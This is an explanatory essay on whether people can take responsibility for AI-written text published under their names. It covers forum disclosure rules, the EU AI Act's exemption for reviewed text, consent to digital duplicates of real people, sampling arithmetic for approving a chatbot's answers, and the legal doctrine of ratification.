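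*Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024) describes another speech in his cloned voice, which the party released in February 2024 to claim victory in the general election. His approval of the December script did not cover this speech, so he would have had to approve the new text too. He would have had much less time to do so, because the result was only days old.

### What readers want from an author

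*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a November 2025 essay posted under the name TsviBT on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, makes the strictest case against treating approved text as one's own. TsviBT argues that the thinking behind a text matters because readers use the text to learn about the mind that produced it and to decide how far to trust that person next time. The essay therefore rejects the argument that if two people produce identical texts through different thought processes, the difference can't matter because a reader sees only the text.

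In this report, testimony means a statement that a speaker asks others to believe on her word and takes responsibility for. TsviBT's version is more demanding. Someone who asserts something stakes a little reputation on it, and other people keep track of who is reliable on which subjects. The speaker should also be open to questions about what she meant, what she considered and rejected, and what she is still unsure of. Readers want to trace a claim to its source, because several people repeating one rumour don't count as several witnesses.

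The newsletter's sentence fails on all these counts. Suppose two nurses separately tell the night manager that the rota is dangerous, and both got the idea from the quotation. The manager may think he has three independent opinions, from two nurses and a sleep researcher, when all three came from an editor who wanted a stronger story. Varga had staked nothing on the sentence and could not yet have answered for it.

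TsviBT also points out that thinking hard about a text makes it truer only if you would change the text when you found something wrong. This helps to separate good approval from bad. Khan could presumably have struck out a line, but by Friday Varga could only accept or reject what people had already read, however carefully she thought about the sentence.

The essay then presents a dilemma for people who publish AI text. If the text contains something surprising that they have not investigated, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to publish it.

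In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026), the editor Justis Mills gives an example of what people miss when they only review a text. He had to revise an academic paper's abstract to satisfy the paper's reviewers, and he asked Claude for a new version. It looked good, and he was ready to approve it. He decided to write his own from scratch instead, and while doing so he noticed that Claude's version included unnecessary things and stressed unimportant ones. This is one editor's experience with one abstract, but it fits the evidence that people accept altered versions of their own answers, and it suggests that people notice faults when writing that they miss when reading.

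### Replies to the testimony argument

TsviBT claims that, as of 2025, language models lack the mental states that matter in communication. Many commenters disagreed, and some pointed to models that plan, run code and correct themselves. The argument about attribution doesn't depend on who is right because, as one commenter observed, even if models turn out to have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. For example, a model's reasons for thinking the rota dangerous would not be Varga's reasons, even if they were excellent.

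The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a person can understand something without being able to explain it well. A commenter on Mills's essay pointed out that most people who write scientific papers are not native English speakers, and that a model lets them write almost as if in their own language. It would be unfair to tell such a scientist that she could have put her results better herself if she understood them. But the people who gain most from the model's English may also be the least able to notice when it has changed "suggests" to "shows".

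Another reply is that close review is itself testimony. If Varga writes, "I asked a model to summarise these incident reports, I have checked the summary against them, and it is accurate," she is giving her own word. Readers can ask how she checked and blame her if the summary is wrong. This seems right, and it is the best defence of publishing approved text. But her testimony is the sentence about checking, and it supports the summary only as far as she checked it. An editor who omits that sentence and puts her name on the summary leaves out the part she can vouch for.

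How carefully people review AI text also varies widely. In his *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes that anyone who posts AI text, other than as a sample of what a model wrote, must have improved it and checked that its references exist and support what it says. He criticizes people who skim the output and decide that it looks good. He thinks writing a comment should never take much less effort than its readers will spend reading it.

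LessWrong's 2025 guideline was that people who used AI writing help should spend at least one minute for every 50 words. For a 1,500-word post that is half an hour, or about five times as long as it takes to read at 250 words a minute. For Varga's nine-word quotation it is eleven seconds, which is obviously too little, because she needs to check the rota and the evidence on night shifts, and that takes just as long however short the sentence is.

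### A number and some memories

A commenter on TsviBT's essay compared two hypothetical posts to show when it matters who wrote something. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, in a form that is easy to verify. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The second post is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, which the poster gathered by interviewing Vietnam War veterans in nursing homes. If a language model turns out to have written both, the number is as valuable as before because anyone can check it, but the veterans' stories are worthless as evidence, however realistic they are.

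A mathematician's approval of the number adds little beyond saving other people some trouble, because they could do the arithmetic without her. Approval can't turn the stories into testimony, because no veteran lived through the events in them. If a real veteran read one and said it was just like what he saw, he would be giving new testimony, and the useful next step would be to interview him.

Most attributed text falls between these cases. Varga's sentence about the rota can be partly checked against the hospital's incident figures, but the nurses who read it have neither the figures nor the time, so they rely on her having judged the evidence. Her approval can stand in for authorship only if she has made that judgement, and readers can rely on it only once she tells them she has.

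The comment arose from a dispute about an essay that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, published on LessWrong in 2025. The essay was about how AI might let religious communities shut out the rest of the world for centuries. A note at the top presented it as an experiment in a breezier style and invited opinions on it, without mentioning AI. After publication, Shlegeris disclosed in a comment that Claude Opus 4.1 had substantially written the essay. He shared the conversation and explained that he had given the model a detailed outline, an old draft and one of his earlier essays as a guide to his style. He had then gone back and forth with it and heavily edited the result. He believed he had complied with the forum's rules. One reader complained that he had no way to opt out of having this prank played on him. Shlegeris answered that he hadn't meant it as a prank and had wanted to write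 faster and better.

The Collatz commenter worried about the first-person lines. The essay says that Shlegeris spent a lot of unsupervised time online as a teenager, that this was good for him, and that many people he knows are more optimistic than he is. If Claude had made those up, they would be closer to the invented veterans than to the number. But both passages appear word for word in the draft Shlegeris wrote before involving the model, which he had posted. The commenter added a correction accepting that the lines were honest.

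Shlegeris could show this because he had kept the draft, which was better evidence than any assurance that he stood by the essay. But readers had to take the outcome on trust until they knew there was something to ask about. A disclosure at the top of the essay when it was published would have let them decide for themselves how to read it.

### "I stand by it as if I'd written it"

In March 2026 LessWrong changed its rules, citing TsviBT's essay as an influence. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put AI text in a marked block whose heading names the model. The rule covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. It does not cover light editing by a model or research done with its help, provided the author writes the words. Software screens posts for unmarked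 AI text and rejects those that score too high.

According to the announcement, posting someone else's sentences is bad even when nobody minds losing the credit, because readers come away with a wrong idea of what the poster believes. If a reader asks her why she is so confident of a claim, she may have to answer that she didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't that confident. The moderators say only that a model's text is not the testimony of the human who posts it, and don't claim to know whether a model can testify.

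Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, objected to the rule. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini model with samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. By his reading, the rule would have required the label on several of his popular posts, and he expected readers to take the label as a sign of low-quality text. He suggested that authors should instead be able to declare that they stand by a post "as much as if I'd written it myself". He said he would cut anything the model added that he considered false testimony.

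A moderator replied that he basically didn't trust people to make that judgement correctly, especially as models become more persuasive. New users were submitting a flood of poor AI text every day with just such declarations attached. Asked whether only beginners had this problem, he said that he had hoped so, but that well-regarded members were making the same mistake, less often but still too often. Another forum with many of the same readers had similar trouble. Some low-effort AI posts there opened by claiming that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text, and in July 2026 the forum replaced authors' own disclosures with automatic labels.

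The moderators were not mainly accusing people of lying. Under Nanda's declaration, an author has to compare how firmly he stands by the text with how firmly he would have stood by a text he never wrote, and he can easily be sincere about that but wrong. What people say about a text can also differ from how they feel about it. In the ghostwriting experiments, some people didn't feel that they owned AI text, yet didn't say that AI had written it.

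Still, the disagreement was smaller than it first looked. The moderator said that Nanda's standard was roughly the one he used. He offered to review heavily edited posts before publication and waive the block if he agreed that the author stood behind everything in them. Another moderator told Nanda that his posts were fine as long as he wasn't worried that someone would ask why he was so confident of a claim and find that he didn't endorse it. The forum's detector had scored all four posts Nanda listed at zero.

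"I stand by it" can be enough if someone other than the author has checked it and did so before publication. Varga's reply on Friday meets neither condition.

Refusing such declarations has a drawback. Readers who skip every marked block will miss some careful work, and a writer who expects that has a reason to hide the model's part. The moderators tried to reduce the problem by making the blocks unobtrusive, mostly with a change of typeface, but several readers then complained that they couldn't tell where the AI text ended.

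### The European Union's exemption for reviewed text

European law takes nearly the opposite approach to LessWrong's. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

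The reasoning is sensible for most news. If a newspaper uses a model to write up election results, and an editor checks the figures and the paper answers for mistakes, readers have someone to complain to and would gain little from knowing who composed the sentences. LessWrong's rule would still put the same text in a block, however well the editor had checked it, because the rule is meant to show whose thinking a post contains. ICMJE falls between the two because it requires authors both to take full responsibility and to disclose the AI use.

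If the hospital is in the EU and the safety of its night shifts is a matter of public interest, the editor probably had no duty under this provision to tell readers that a model wrote Varga's quotation, because he read the sentence before printing it and the hospital holds editorial responsibility for the newsletter. Whether Varga approved the quotation makes no difference, since the exemption depends on the publisher's review. Other laws may protect her, and the hospital is still responsible for having published something false. The exemption means only that the editor didn't have to label the text as AI-generated, not that he was entitled to present it as hers.

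The editorial exemption covers only text. The same article requires disclosure of deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing recording of the sentence in Varga's cloned voice would need a label even if she had consented and the hospital's editors had reviewed it. The caption on Khan's speech is the kind of disclosure the rule requires.

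### What a person can adopt later

Varga can take responsibility for a sentence she didn't write, but how much that achieves depends on what the sentence is used to do. Philosophers use the term speech acts for things people do by saying words, such as stating, promising and apologising. The table covers five hypothetical cases. In each, the newsletter credits her with a different AI-written sentence on Wednesday, and she adopts it on Friday.

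| Kind of statement | Sentence printed on Wednesday | What her yes on Friday can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | "The new night rota will put patients at risk." | She holds and answers for the opinion |
| Offer | "I will review any ward's rota free of charge." | The offer is open from Friday |
| Forecast | "This rota will cause a serious drug error within a month." | She makes the forecast on Friday, with Friday's knowledge |
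| First-hand report | "On Monday night I saw two nurses asleep at their desks." | Nothing, unless she was there and saw it |
| Apology | "I am sorry that I used to recommend twelve-hour nights." | At most, a new apology on Friday |

Opinions are the easiest to adopt because people often hold opinions they have never voiced, and can agree with a sentence they didn't write. Offers are nearly as easy. A ward manager who reads the offer on Wednesday can accept it once Varga confirms it, and will hardly care who drafted it. If he had written to accept it on Thursday, before she confirmed it, whether she owes him a review depends on the law on ratifying contracts.

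Unlike an opinion, a forecast gets much of its value from when it was made. Suppose that on Wednesday an AI forecasts a serious drug error, the error happens on Thursday, and Varga approves the forecast on Friday. She may sincerely say that she would have predicted the error, but she deserves no credit for predicting it, and anyone who tracks experts' forecasts should leave this one out of her record.

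A first-hand report is evidence only because the person reporting was there. If Varga spent Monday night at home, she can't adopt the report without lying. If she was on the ward and did see two nurses asleep, the model's text was right by luck, and she can now give a true account, which would be her own report, made on Friday. Witnesses often sign statements that a police officer has written up, but the officer writes down what the witness has just told him, whereas the model had no account from Varga to work from.

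Approval is also least reliable for reports of this kind. She can check an opinion by thinking about the question again, but she can check what she saw only against her memory, which the printed sentence may already have altered. The editor should ask her what she saw on Monday before he shows her the sentence, and print her answer.

Apologies are harder to classify. People do apologise in borrowed words, such as a printed card or a letter that a friend or chatbot helped to phrase. Someone who chooses a card, signs it and posts it has apologised, even though a stranger wrote the verse. But the person apologising has to decide to do it, and that decision is a large part of what the other person wants. On Wednesday Varga had not decided to apologise. A nurse who spent years on the shifts Varga recommended might read the apology and forgive her on Thursday, when Varga didn't yet know the apology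 existed.

An organisation's apology may be easier to adopt. If a press office apologises for a hospital's mistake without clearing it with the director, she can endorse the apology later, and patients may reasonably accept that the hospital has apologised, because they wanted the institution to admit fault and put things right. Varga's apology is personal, so if she regrets her old advice, she should write to the nurse herself and tell him that she had not written the one in the newsletter or seen it before it was published.

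## Approving a digital duplicate that speaks many times

Suppose the hospital trains a chatbot on Dr Varga's papers and lectures and offers it to staff as "Ask Dr Varga". By the time anyone tells her about it, it has answered 10,000 questions about sleep and shift work. She spends an hour with it, reads perhaps twenty answers, likes them and gives blanket approval to the chatbot, which will give another hundred answers the next day.

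Varga's approval of the chatbot is like a senior doctor recommending a new registrar to a ward as someone to ask for advice. The doctor is responsible for her recommendation, and if the registrar turns out to be reckless, people can fairly ask why she made it, but his advice is still his own. Unlike the registrar, though, the chatbot speaks as Varga, so a nurse who gets a foolish answer from it will probably think less of her.

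Some problems with a digital duplicate don't show up in any single answer. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a designer called Maya whose duplicate drafts her emails and later attends meetings for her. It agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have put bluntly. Someone who checked the emails one at a time might approve each of them without noticing that, over a month, the duplicate had made Maya seem more obliging than she is.

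### Five conditions

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a general test for digital duplicates, which *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* later applied to Holocaust testimony. They wanted conditions that people with very different moral views could accept. In their view, making and using a duplicate is permissible if all of these hold:

- the person has given informed consent to its creation and its continuing use;
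- it does at least some good;
- the people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm;
- nothing about the situation calls for the real person.

The last condition covers situations like listening to your wife talk about her day, where sending a duplicate would defeat the point. The good a duplicate must do can be as small as amusing its owner, although a fraudster can't count his own profit. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* suggests that this requires too little, because AI systems harm the environment and depend on data workers who may work in poor conditions.

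Danaher and Nyholm argue that for a person to consent, she must know who is copying her and why. She should be able to see the duplicate or talk to it before other people can, so that she can veto it. Her consent must also be ongoing, so she can withdraw it at any time and the makers must ask again before they change what the duplicate is or does. If Varga has approved a chatbot that answers questions about sleep, the hospital must ask her again before the chatbot speaks in her cloned voice or advises nurses in a dispute over the rota. The hospital should arguably also ask before replacing the underlying language model, since every answer may change. Danaher and Nyholm accept that people will argue about what counts as a new use.

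Ask Martin did not meet the consent condition when Seligman's former student built it, but the principle doesn't imply that building it was wrong. Danaher and Nyholm offer one set of conditions that is enough to make a duplicate permissible, so a duplicate that fails one of them may still be permissible. They also allow that some of the conditions could be relaxed in some contexts. A critic of a duplicate approved only after it was built needs another argument, such as that the person had a claim to decide beforehand.

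The principle doesn't help the defender much either. Consent given after three months can cover the duplicate's continued use if the person now knows the facts, has examined the system and can stop it. But the condition also requires consent to the duplicate's creation, which has already happened. So the principle can permit "Ask Dr Varga" from Friday onwards, but it doesn't settle the status of the first 10,000 answers.

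*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* also asks whether anyone can truly consent to a duplicate, and compares such consent to agreeing to be a slave. The comparison seems too strong for a chatbot that Varga can switch off. Agreeing to slavery is wrong in large part because you give up the power to change your mind, and Varga keeps that power. The comparison has more force against an agreement that lets a company speak as her forever.

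In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) instead treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts and judge them mainly by harm and proportionality. Four values support that judgement: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value can differ between contexts such as medicine and entertainment. The framework, which Nyholm co-authored, came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to the preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025).

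Suppose a museum makes a talking duplicate of a living potter that tells visitors how she fires her glazes, while the hospital's chatbot, speaking as Varga, tells nurses which sleeping tablets are safe before a drive home. Neither institution asked first, so Danaher and Nyholm's principle permits neither duplicate. Under the newer framework, it is natural to treat the two differently, because the museum's duplicate is unlikely to hurt anyone. If both women later say they don't mind, the potter's approval removes most of what was troubling about the museum's duplicate, but Varga's does not change the risk to a nurse who takes the wrong tablet.

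The framework's flexibility is a weakness because the producer usually does the weighing, at least at first, and will tend to judge his own case leniently. A producer who hasn't built a duplicate yet would do better to use the stricter list. The weighing is more useful for deciding what to do about a duplicate that already exists.

### How much of the person the copy captures

Nobody can give informed consent to a duplicate without some idea of how well it represents her. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well duplicates represented 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and preferences. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers and had it respond as that person to new questions, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The people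 answered the same questions themselves, in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes.

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. It would be 1 if the twins tracked the differences between people perfectly and 0 if they didn't track them.

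| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Fourteen facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The model was 75% accurate, but it scored almost as well when it had no information about the person. Most people give fairly similar answers to most questions, and a language model can predict those answers fairly well. The correlation is a better measure of whether a duplicate captures an individual, and 0.20 means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

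This matters for attribution because people consult a named expert for the views that set her apart. "Ask Dr Varga" might advise a dark bedroom and less coffee, and she would agree with every word, as would any other sleep researcher. She could read twenty such answers and learn almost nothing about what the chatbot will say on the questions where she and her colleagues disagree.

Peng and colleagues also list five ways in which the twins distorted people. The twins differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and were more rational than the humans. The last of these could make approval easier to get, because it is pleasant to see yourself presented as consistently a little more reasonable than you are, and you may be slow to point out the difference.

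These were ordinary people answering surveys, and an expert with thirty years of publications gives a model far more to work with, at least on her own subject. An earlier project that built duplicates from two-hour interviews did much better. Its duplicates matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public and that the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions. Comparing the duplicates with people's own second answers is still fair, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

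### Passing for someone

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a duplicate can pass for its original. They used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several simulations of the volunteer, all on a small language model. Judges then ranked the volunteer's real reply to a question and the simulated replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any other. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred a simulation.

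Most of the hospital's staff are in the same position as the strangers. They have seen Varga's name on a poster but could not tell whether an answer sounds like her.

Guo and colleagues also found that training the model on the messages mainly taught it the volunteer's style, while looking up old messages when answering did more to capture opinions. If style and opinions come from different parts of the system, a duplicate can get a person's voice exactly right and her opinions wrong. This matters for approval because someone who tries her own duplicate for an hour will notice the voice first.

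In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran a Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge exchanges messages for up to ten minutes with two players, one of whom is supposed to be a particular friend, and then says which one is real. The team built a system to imitate the lead author, using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography that he supplied. Judges picked the system over a friend who was also imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, but they picked the author over the system in 13 of 20.

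Neither result differs reliably from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). With ten rounds, the system would have needed nine wins to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The author was also typing in two chats at once in the rounds he played against it, which probably put him at a disadvantage. The game is hard even without a machine. When the team first ran it with groups of friends, the judges found the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, so a current one might well do better.

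The judges' comments about the system are more useful than its score. It overused his emojis and opened with "Yo bruh" three times. One friend insulted the player he was talking to and became suspicious when he got no retort, because the real man "would've pushed back". Failing to object is a much more serious fault in a duplicate than using too many emojis, since a person's objections are a large part of what she thinks.

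Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the author approved of what the system said. The players discussed how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, stop a runaway train and defuse a bomb in a museum. Such conversations show how someone chats but very little about what he would be willing to publish under his name. The judges relied on what they already knew of the author to recognise him, but only he can approve the system's words, and his approval depends on what he thinks now.

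*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes how a team further trained GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The team put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and took four answers from the model to each question without picking out the good ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's philosophy then tried to identify his answer among the five. They were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, the researchers had expected the experts to be right at least 80% of the time. Ordinary participants got 1.2 questions right out of five, barely better than guessing.

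The experts did worst on whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Eleven of the 25 chose a machine answer that some robots already have beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, that today's smart machines don't have beliefs and the best way to make a robot that does is still to "have a baby". Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, attributes the errors to Dennett's body of work rather than to carelessness. For most of his career, Dennett famously argued that if you can best predict a chess computer by treating it as having beliefs, then it has them. He became more sceptical about AI late in life but wrote much less about that. The model had learned a sort of average of his writings, which the experts also knew.

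The answer that experts most often took for Dennett's was therefore one he had just contradicted. This result comes from a single question, but it shows what could happen when a producer can't reach the person named and asks that person's colleagues instead. They may confirm in good faith that the words sound exactly like her, even though she may have changed her mind.

Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", a few were nonsense or failed to grasp his views, and a few of the best said something he "would sign on to without further ado". He praised most of the answers but was ready to adopt only the last few, even though he had agreed to the project and enjoyed that sort of experiment.

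The team asked Dennett's permission before building the model, promised to publish none of its text without his consent, and gave the public no direct access to it. He therefore had item approval of anything published, on top of his blanket approval of the experiment. Danaher and Nyholm think that this duplicate met all five of their conditions. Even after agreeing to this experiment, Dennett kept calling for laws to restrict some uses of such systems, and he later wanted a ban on what he called "counterfeit people".

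Researchers have mostly asked judges whether a duplicate sounds right, or compared its answers with the person's own. Neither method shows which answers the person would put her name to. She might have chosen 5 on a scale but also accept 6, or she might share the opinion the duplicate expresses but never publish its wording. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) came closer by asking the people themselves. It gave online survey workers digital twins to help them with surveys, and asked how well the twins' recommendations matched their own choices. About 39% of the workers would recommend the system to others in their field, 29% would not, and the rest were neutral. But they were rating a tool that could save them work, and someone could recommend it while correcting half of its suggestions.

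### Reading a hundred answers out of ten thousand

If Varga can't learn from any study whether she would approve of her own duplicate, she will have to read some of its answers. Suppose the hospital draws 100 of the 10,000 answers at random, and she reads them and disowns none.

If she would disown a fraction *p* of all the answers, the chance that a random hundred contains none of those is (1 − *p*)^100. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%. So if she reads a random hundred and disowns none, she can be 95% confident that she would disown no more than about 3% of all the answers, which could still be some 295 out of 10,000.

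| Answers read, none disowned | 95% upper bound | Possible bad answers in 10,000 | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | nearly 17 hours |

Now suppose she disowns four of the hundred. The best single estimate is that she would disown 400 of the 10,000, but the 95% range runs from roughly 110 to 990 (1.1% to 9.9%). This range leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Calculated the same way, the upper bound after finding none would be about 360 instead of 295. Someone who hears "she rejected only four" is likely to picture a handful of bad answers, when there may be hundreds.

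All these figures assume that the hospital picked the answers at random from the complete log. If the chatbot's builders chose a hundred they were proud of, the calculation is worthless. It is nearly worthless if Varga typed in the questions herself, because a sleep researcher's questions differ from those of a frightened nurse at four in the morning. Seligman vouched for one answer, to a question that a stranger had sent him. Even if that answer had been picked at random, a single good answer would show only that no more than 95% of the rest were bad.

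The figures also assume that she notices every answer she would disown on reflection. People in the choice-blindness experiments missed about half of the reversed versions of their own opinions. If Varga misses half of the answers she would disown, and rejects none of 100 sampled answers, the upper bound is 5.9%, or about 590 answers.

The sample contains only answers that the chatbot has already given. It is a good guide to next month's answers only if the model, its instructions and the questions stay much the same. If the hospital switches to a new model, or a death on a ward leads many people to ask about night staffing, she needs a fresh sample.

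Some bad answers are also worse than others. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 contain dangerous advice about sleeping tablets. A random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing all ten, and Varga would have to read about 2,600 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is far more sensible to search the log for every answer that mentions a drug, a colleague or driving, read all of those, and take a random sample of the rest.

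Varga would also disown some of her own past statements. If she reread a hundred of her old emails to hospital staff and regretted three, a chatbot with four bad answers in a hundred would be doing about as well as she does. But she can remember writing those three emails and correct them, and she had some reason for writing them at the time.

Varga may decide that the chatbot should not send answers on some subjects until she has read them. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting a duplicate act alone only where little is at stake and requiring the person's explicit approval for things like financial commitments. They also warn against relying on instructions to the model to enforce such limits. Their own system repeated its messages even though its instructions forbade it. If Varga's approval depends on the chatbot not discussing medication, the hospital needs a separate filter to block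 those questions, and she should ask to see it working.

### Galloway's six hours

Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster who writes about the troubles of young men, receives 20 to 30 thoughtful emails a day asking for advice and can answer only a fraction of them. According to Galloway (2025) in *Love Algorithmically*, a former teaching assistant who had moved to Google offered to help with a Google Labs avatar. It drew on his podcasts, newsletters, books and public appearances, and its answers were fairly close to how he would have responded. Safeguards steered it away from mental health advice and users under 18, and it directed anyone who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. Neither side paid the other. Galloway had the avatar taken down after it had been live for six hours.

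Galloway had agreed to the plan early in 2025. Reports then emerged of young men who had killed themselves after forming intense relationships with AI companions. He says the turning point was hearing Kara Swisher interview the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 and whose family is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Galloway's nightmare was that a young man might harm himself after seeking guidance and companionship from an AI version of a real person, possibly Galloway himself.

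Galloway's consent was about as good as a producer could hope for. He knew who was building the avatar, what it would draw on and what it was for, and he agreed before it spoke to anyone. But his consent was out of date by launch day, because the world had changed since he gave it. This is a good argument for Danaher and Nyholm's view that consent has to be ongoing, and for asking again just before release even when nobody has altered the system.

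He withdrew because he worried that lonely people might come to depend on a copy of him, though he seems to have thought its answers decent. He could have read a thousand of those answers without finding out whether that would happen. So a person can approve of everything a duplicate says and still not want it to talk to people.

One of Galloway's readers proposed a compromise. People could ask twenty questions or talk for an hour, but would then have to wait a week, and the duplicate would have a drier manner so that it didn't feel like company. Bonagiri and colleagues argue similarly that permissions should be specific in scope, open to inspection and revocable, so that someone who loses confidence in one use can cancel that use. Galloway had no obligation to accept a compromise, and he preferred to end the duplicate.

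Taking a duplicate down stops it from giving new answers, which matters a lot. But people who had already asked Galloway's avatar for investment advice still had that advice, and may have acted on it. Withdrawal also depends on who holds the system. Galloway's avatar went down on the day it went up because a willing partner was running it. If a fan had built it from the podcasts and passed copies to friends, Galloway would have had no single operator to ask to take it down. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that their condition on reducing harm is the hardest to meet because digital things are easy to copy and hard to destroy.

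If Varga withdraws her approval in June, the hospital should switch the chatbot off and tell the people who used it, some of whom will have pasted its answers into ward guidance. It is less obvious what to delete. When their study closed, Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their processed messages and the index their system searched, so nobody can run that impersonator again. Varga would probably want the same done with hers. But if the hospital also deletes the log of answers, a nurse who relied on an answer in April can't show what it said, and Varga can't check what went out under her name. Bonagiri and colleagues want records that show whether a message came from the person, the duplicate or a human using it. The hospital should destroy the duplicate and keep the transcripts for a while, with access limited to the people who need them.

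She should also say why she is withdrawing her approval. If she is retiring and doesn't want a copy of herself working in the building, her opinion of the earlier answers hasn't changed. If she has found that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, staff need to know which answers to ignore.

Varga can't give or withdraw permission on other people's behalf. The archive behind the Personal Imitation Game contained messages exchanged with 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to its use. Wellyanto and colleagues removed names and kept the raw messages on the author's device. They report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages, and that critics objected mainly on behalf of the person at the other end of each conversation, who gets no notice. If the hospital had trained "Ask Dr Varga" on her email as well as her papers,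 a night nurse who once wrote to her in confidence about his insomnia might hear it use his story as an example, and Varga's approval would not make that acceptable to him.

### People who can never approve

A dead person can't approve a digital duplicate afterwards. Danaher and Nyholm think the producer should normally have obtained consent while the person was alive. Failing that, they suggest a period after the death in which nobody may make a duplicate, with possible exceptions such as research on public figures. They mention copyright's 70 years or so as a comparison. Dennett agreed to particular uses by particular people, and it would be a stretch to read that as permission for a public chatbot in his name, given what he said about counterfeit people. He died in April 2024, so nobody can ask him which of its new answers he would endorse.

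Holocaust museums avoid part of the problem by playing recorded answers. In the Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony*, survivors such as Pinchas Gutter recorded answers to many questions, and the system plays the one that best fits a visitor's question. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* notes that the system can't answer a question that has no recording and sometimes plays the wrong one. A mismatched clip can mislead, because a survivor's answer about one camp may seem to describe another. But the survivor did say every word and knew what the recording was for.

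Some living people are also losing the ability to approve. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses chatbots that simulate someone as they were before an illness such as dementia, for a relative who misses them. Its framework would restrict their use when the person did not consent beforehand and has no valid surrogate, and it calls for consent to be reviewed periodically. If a woman with advanced dementia smiles when she hears her old voice telling her old jokes, her daughter may be glad but shouldn't treat the smile as permission.

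## Ratification in the law of agency

Philosophers disagree about whether consent can apply retroactively, but a long-standing legal rule allows it. If someone makes a deal in your name without permission and you later accept it, a court can treat the deal as though you had authorised it from the start. This is called ratification, and it belongs to the law of agency, which governs what happens when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). American judges often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law that is not legislation but carries great weight in court. Sections 4.01 to 4.07 contain the main rules on ratification.

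Suppose Ruth Amadi owns and manages a bakery. Her assistant, Leo, answers routine mail, but she has never let him order stock or speak to the press. On Monday he has a language model write two emails and sends them under her name without showing her. One offers a mill $900 a tonne for ten tonnes of flour. The other answers a trade magazine that had asked about ovens: "The Halden oven is a fire risk, and I would never have one in my bakery." The mill accepts on Tuesday and the magazine prints the opinion on Wednesday. Amadi finds out about both on Thursday.

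### What her approval does

Under section 4.01, if she tells the mill on Thursday that she accepts, the order has the same effect as if she had told Leo to send it. She owes $9,000, the mill owes her the flour, and the contract dates from Tuesday.

If she approves the opinion, the same section treats it as though she had told Leo to send that too. Unlike an order, most opinions create no debts for a court to backdate, but this one might, because the oven's maker may sue for defamation if the oven is safe. By approving the email, Amadi would take on responsibility for it. She might be liable anyway, since employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but after approving it she could no longer argue that talking to the press was outside Leo's job.

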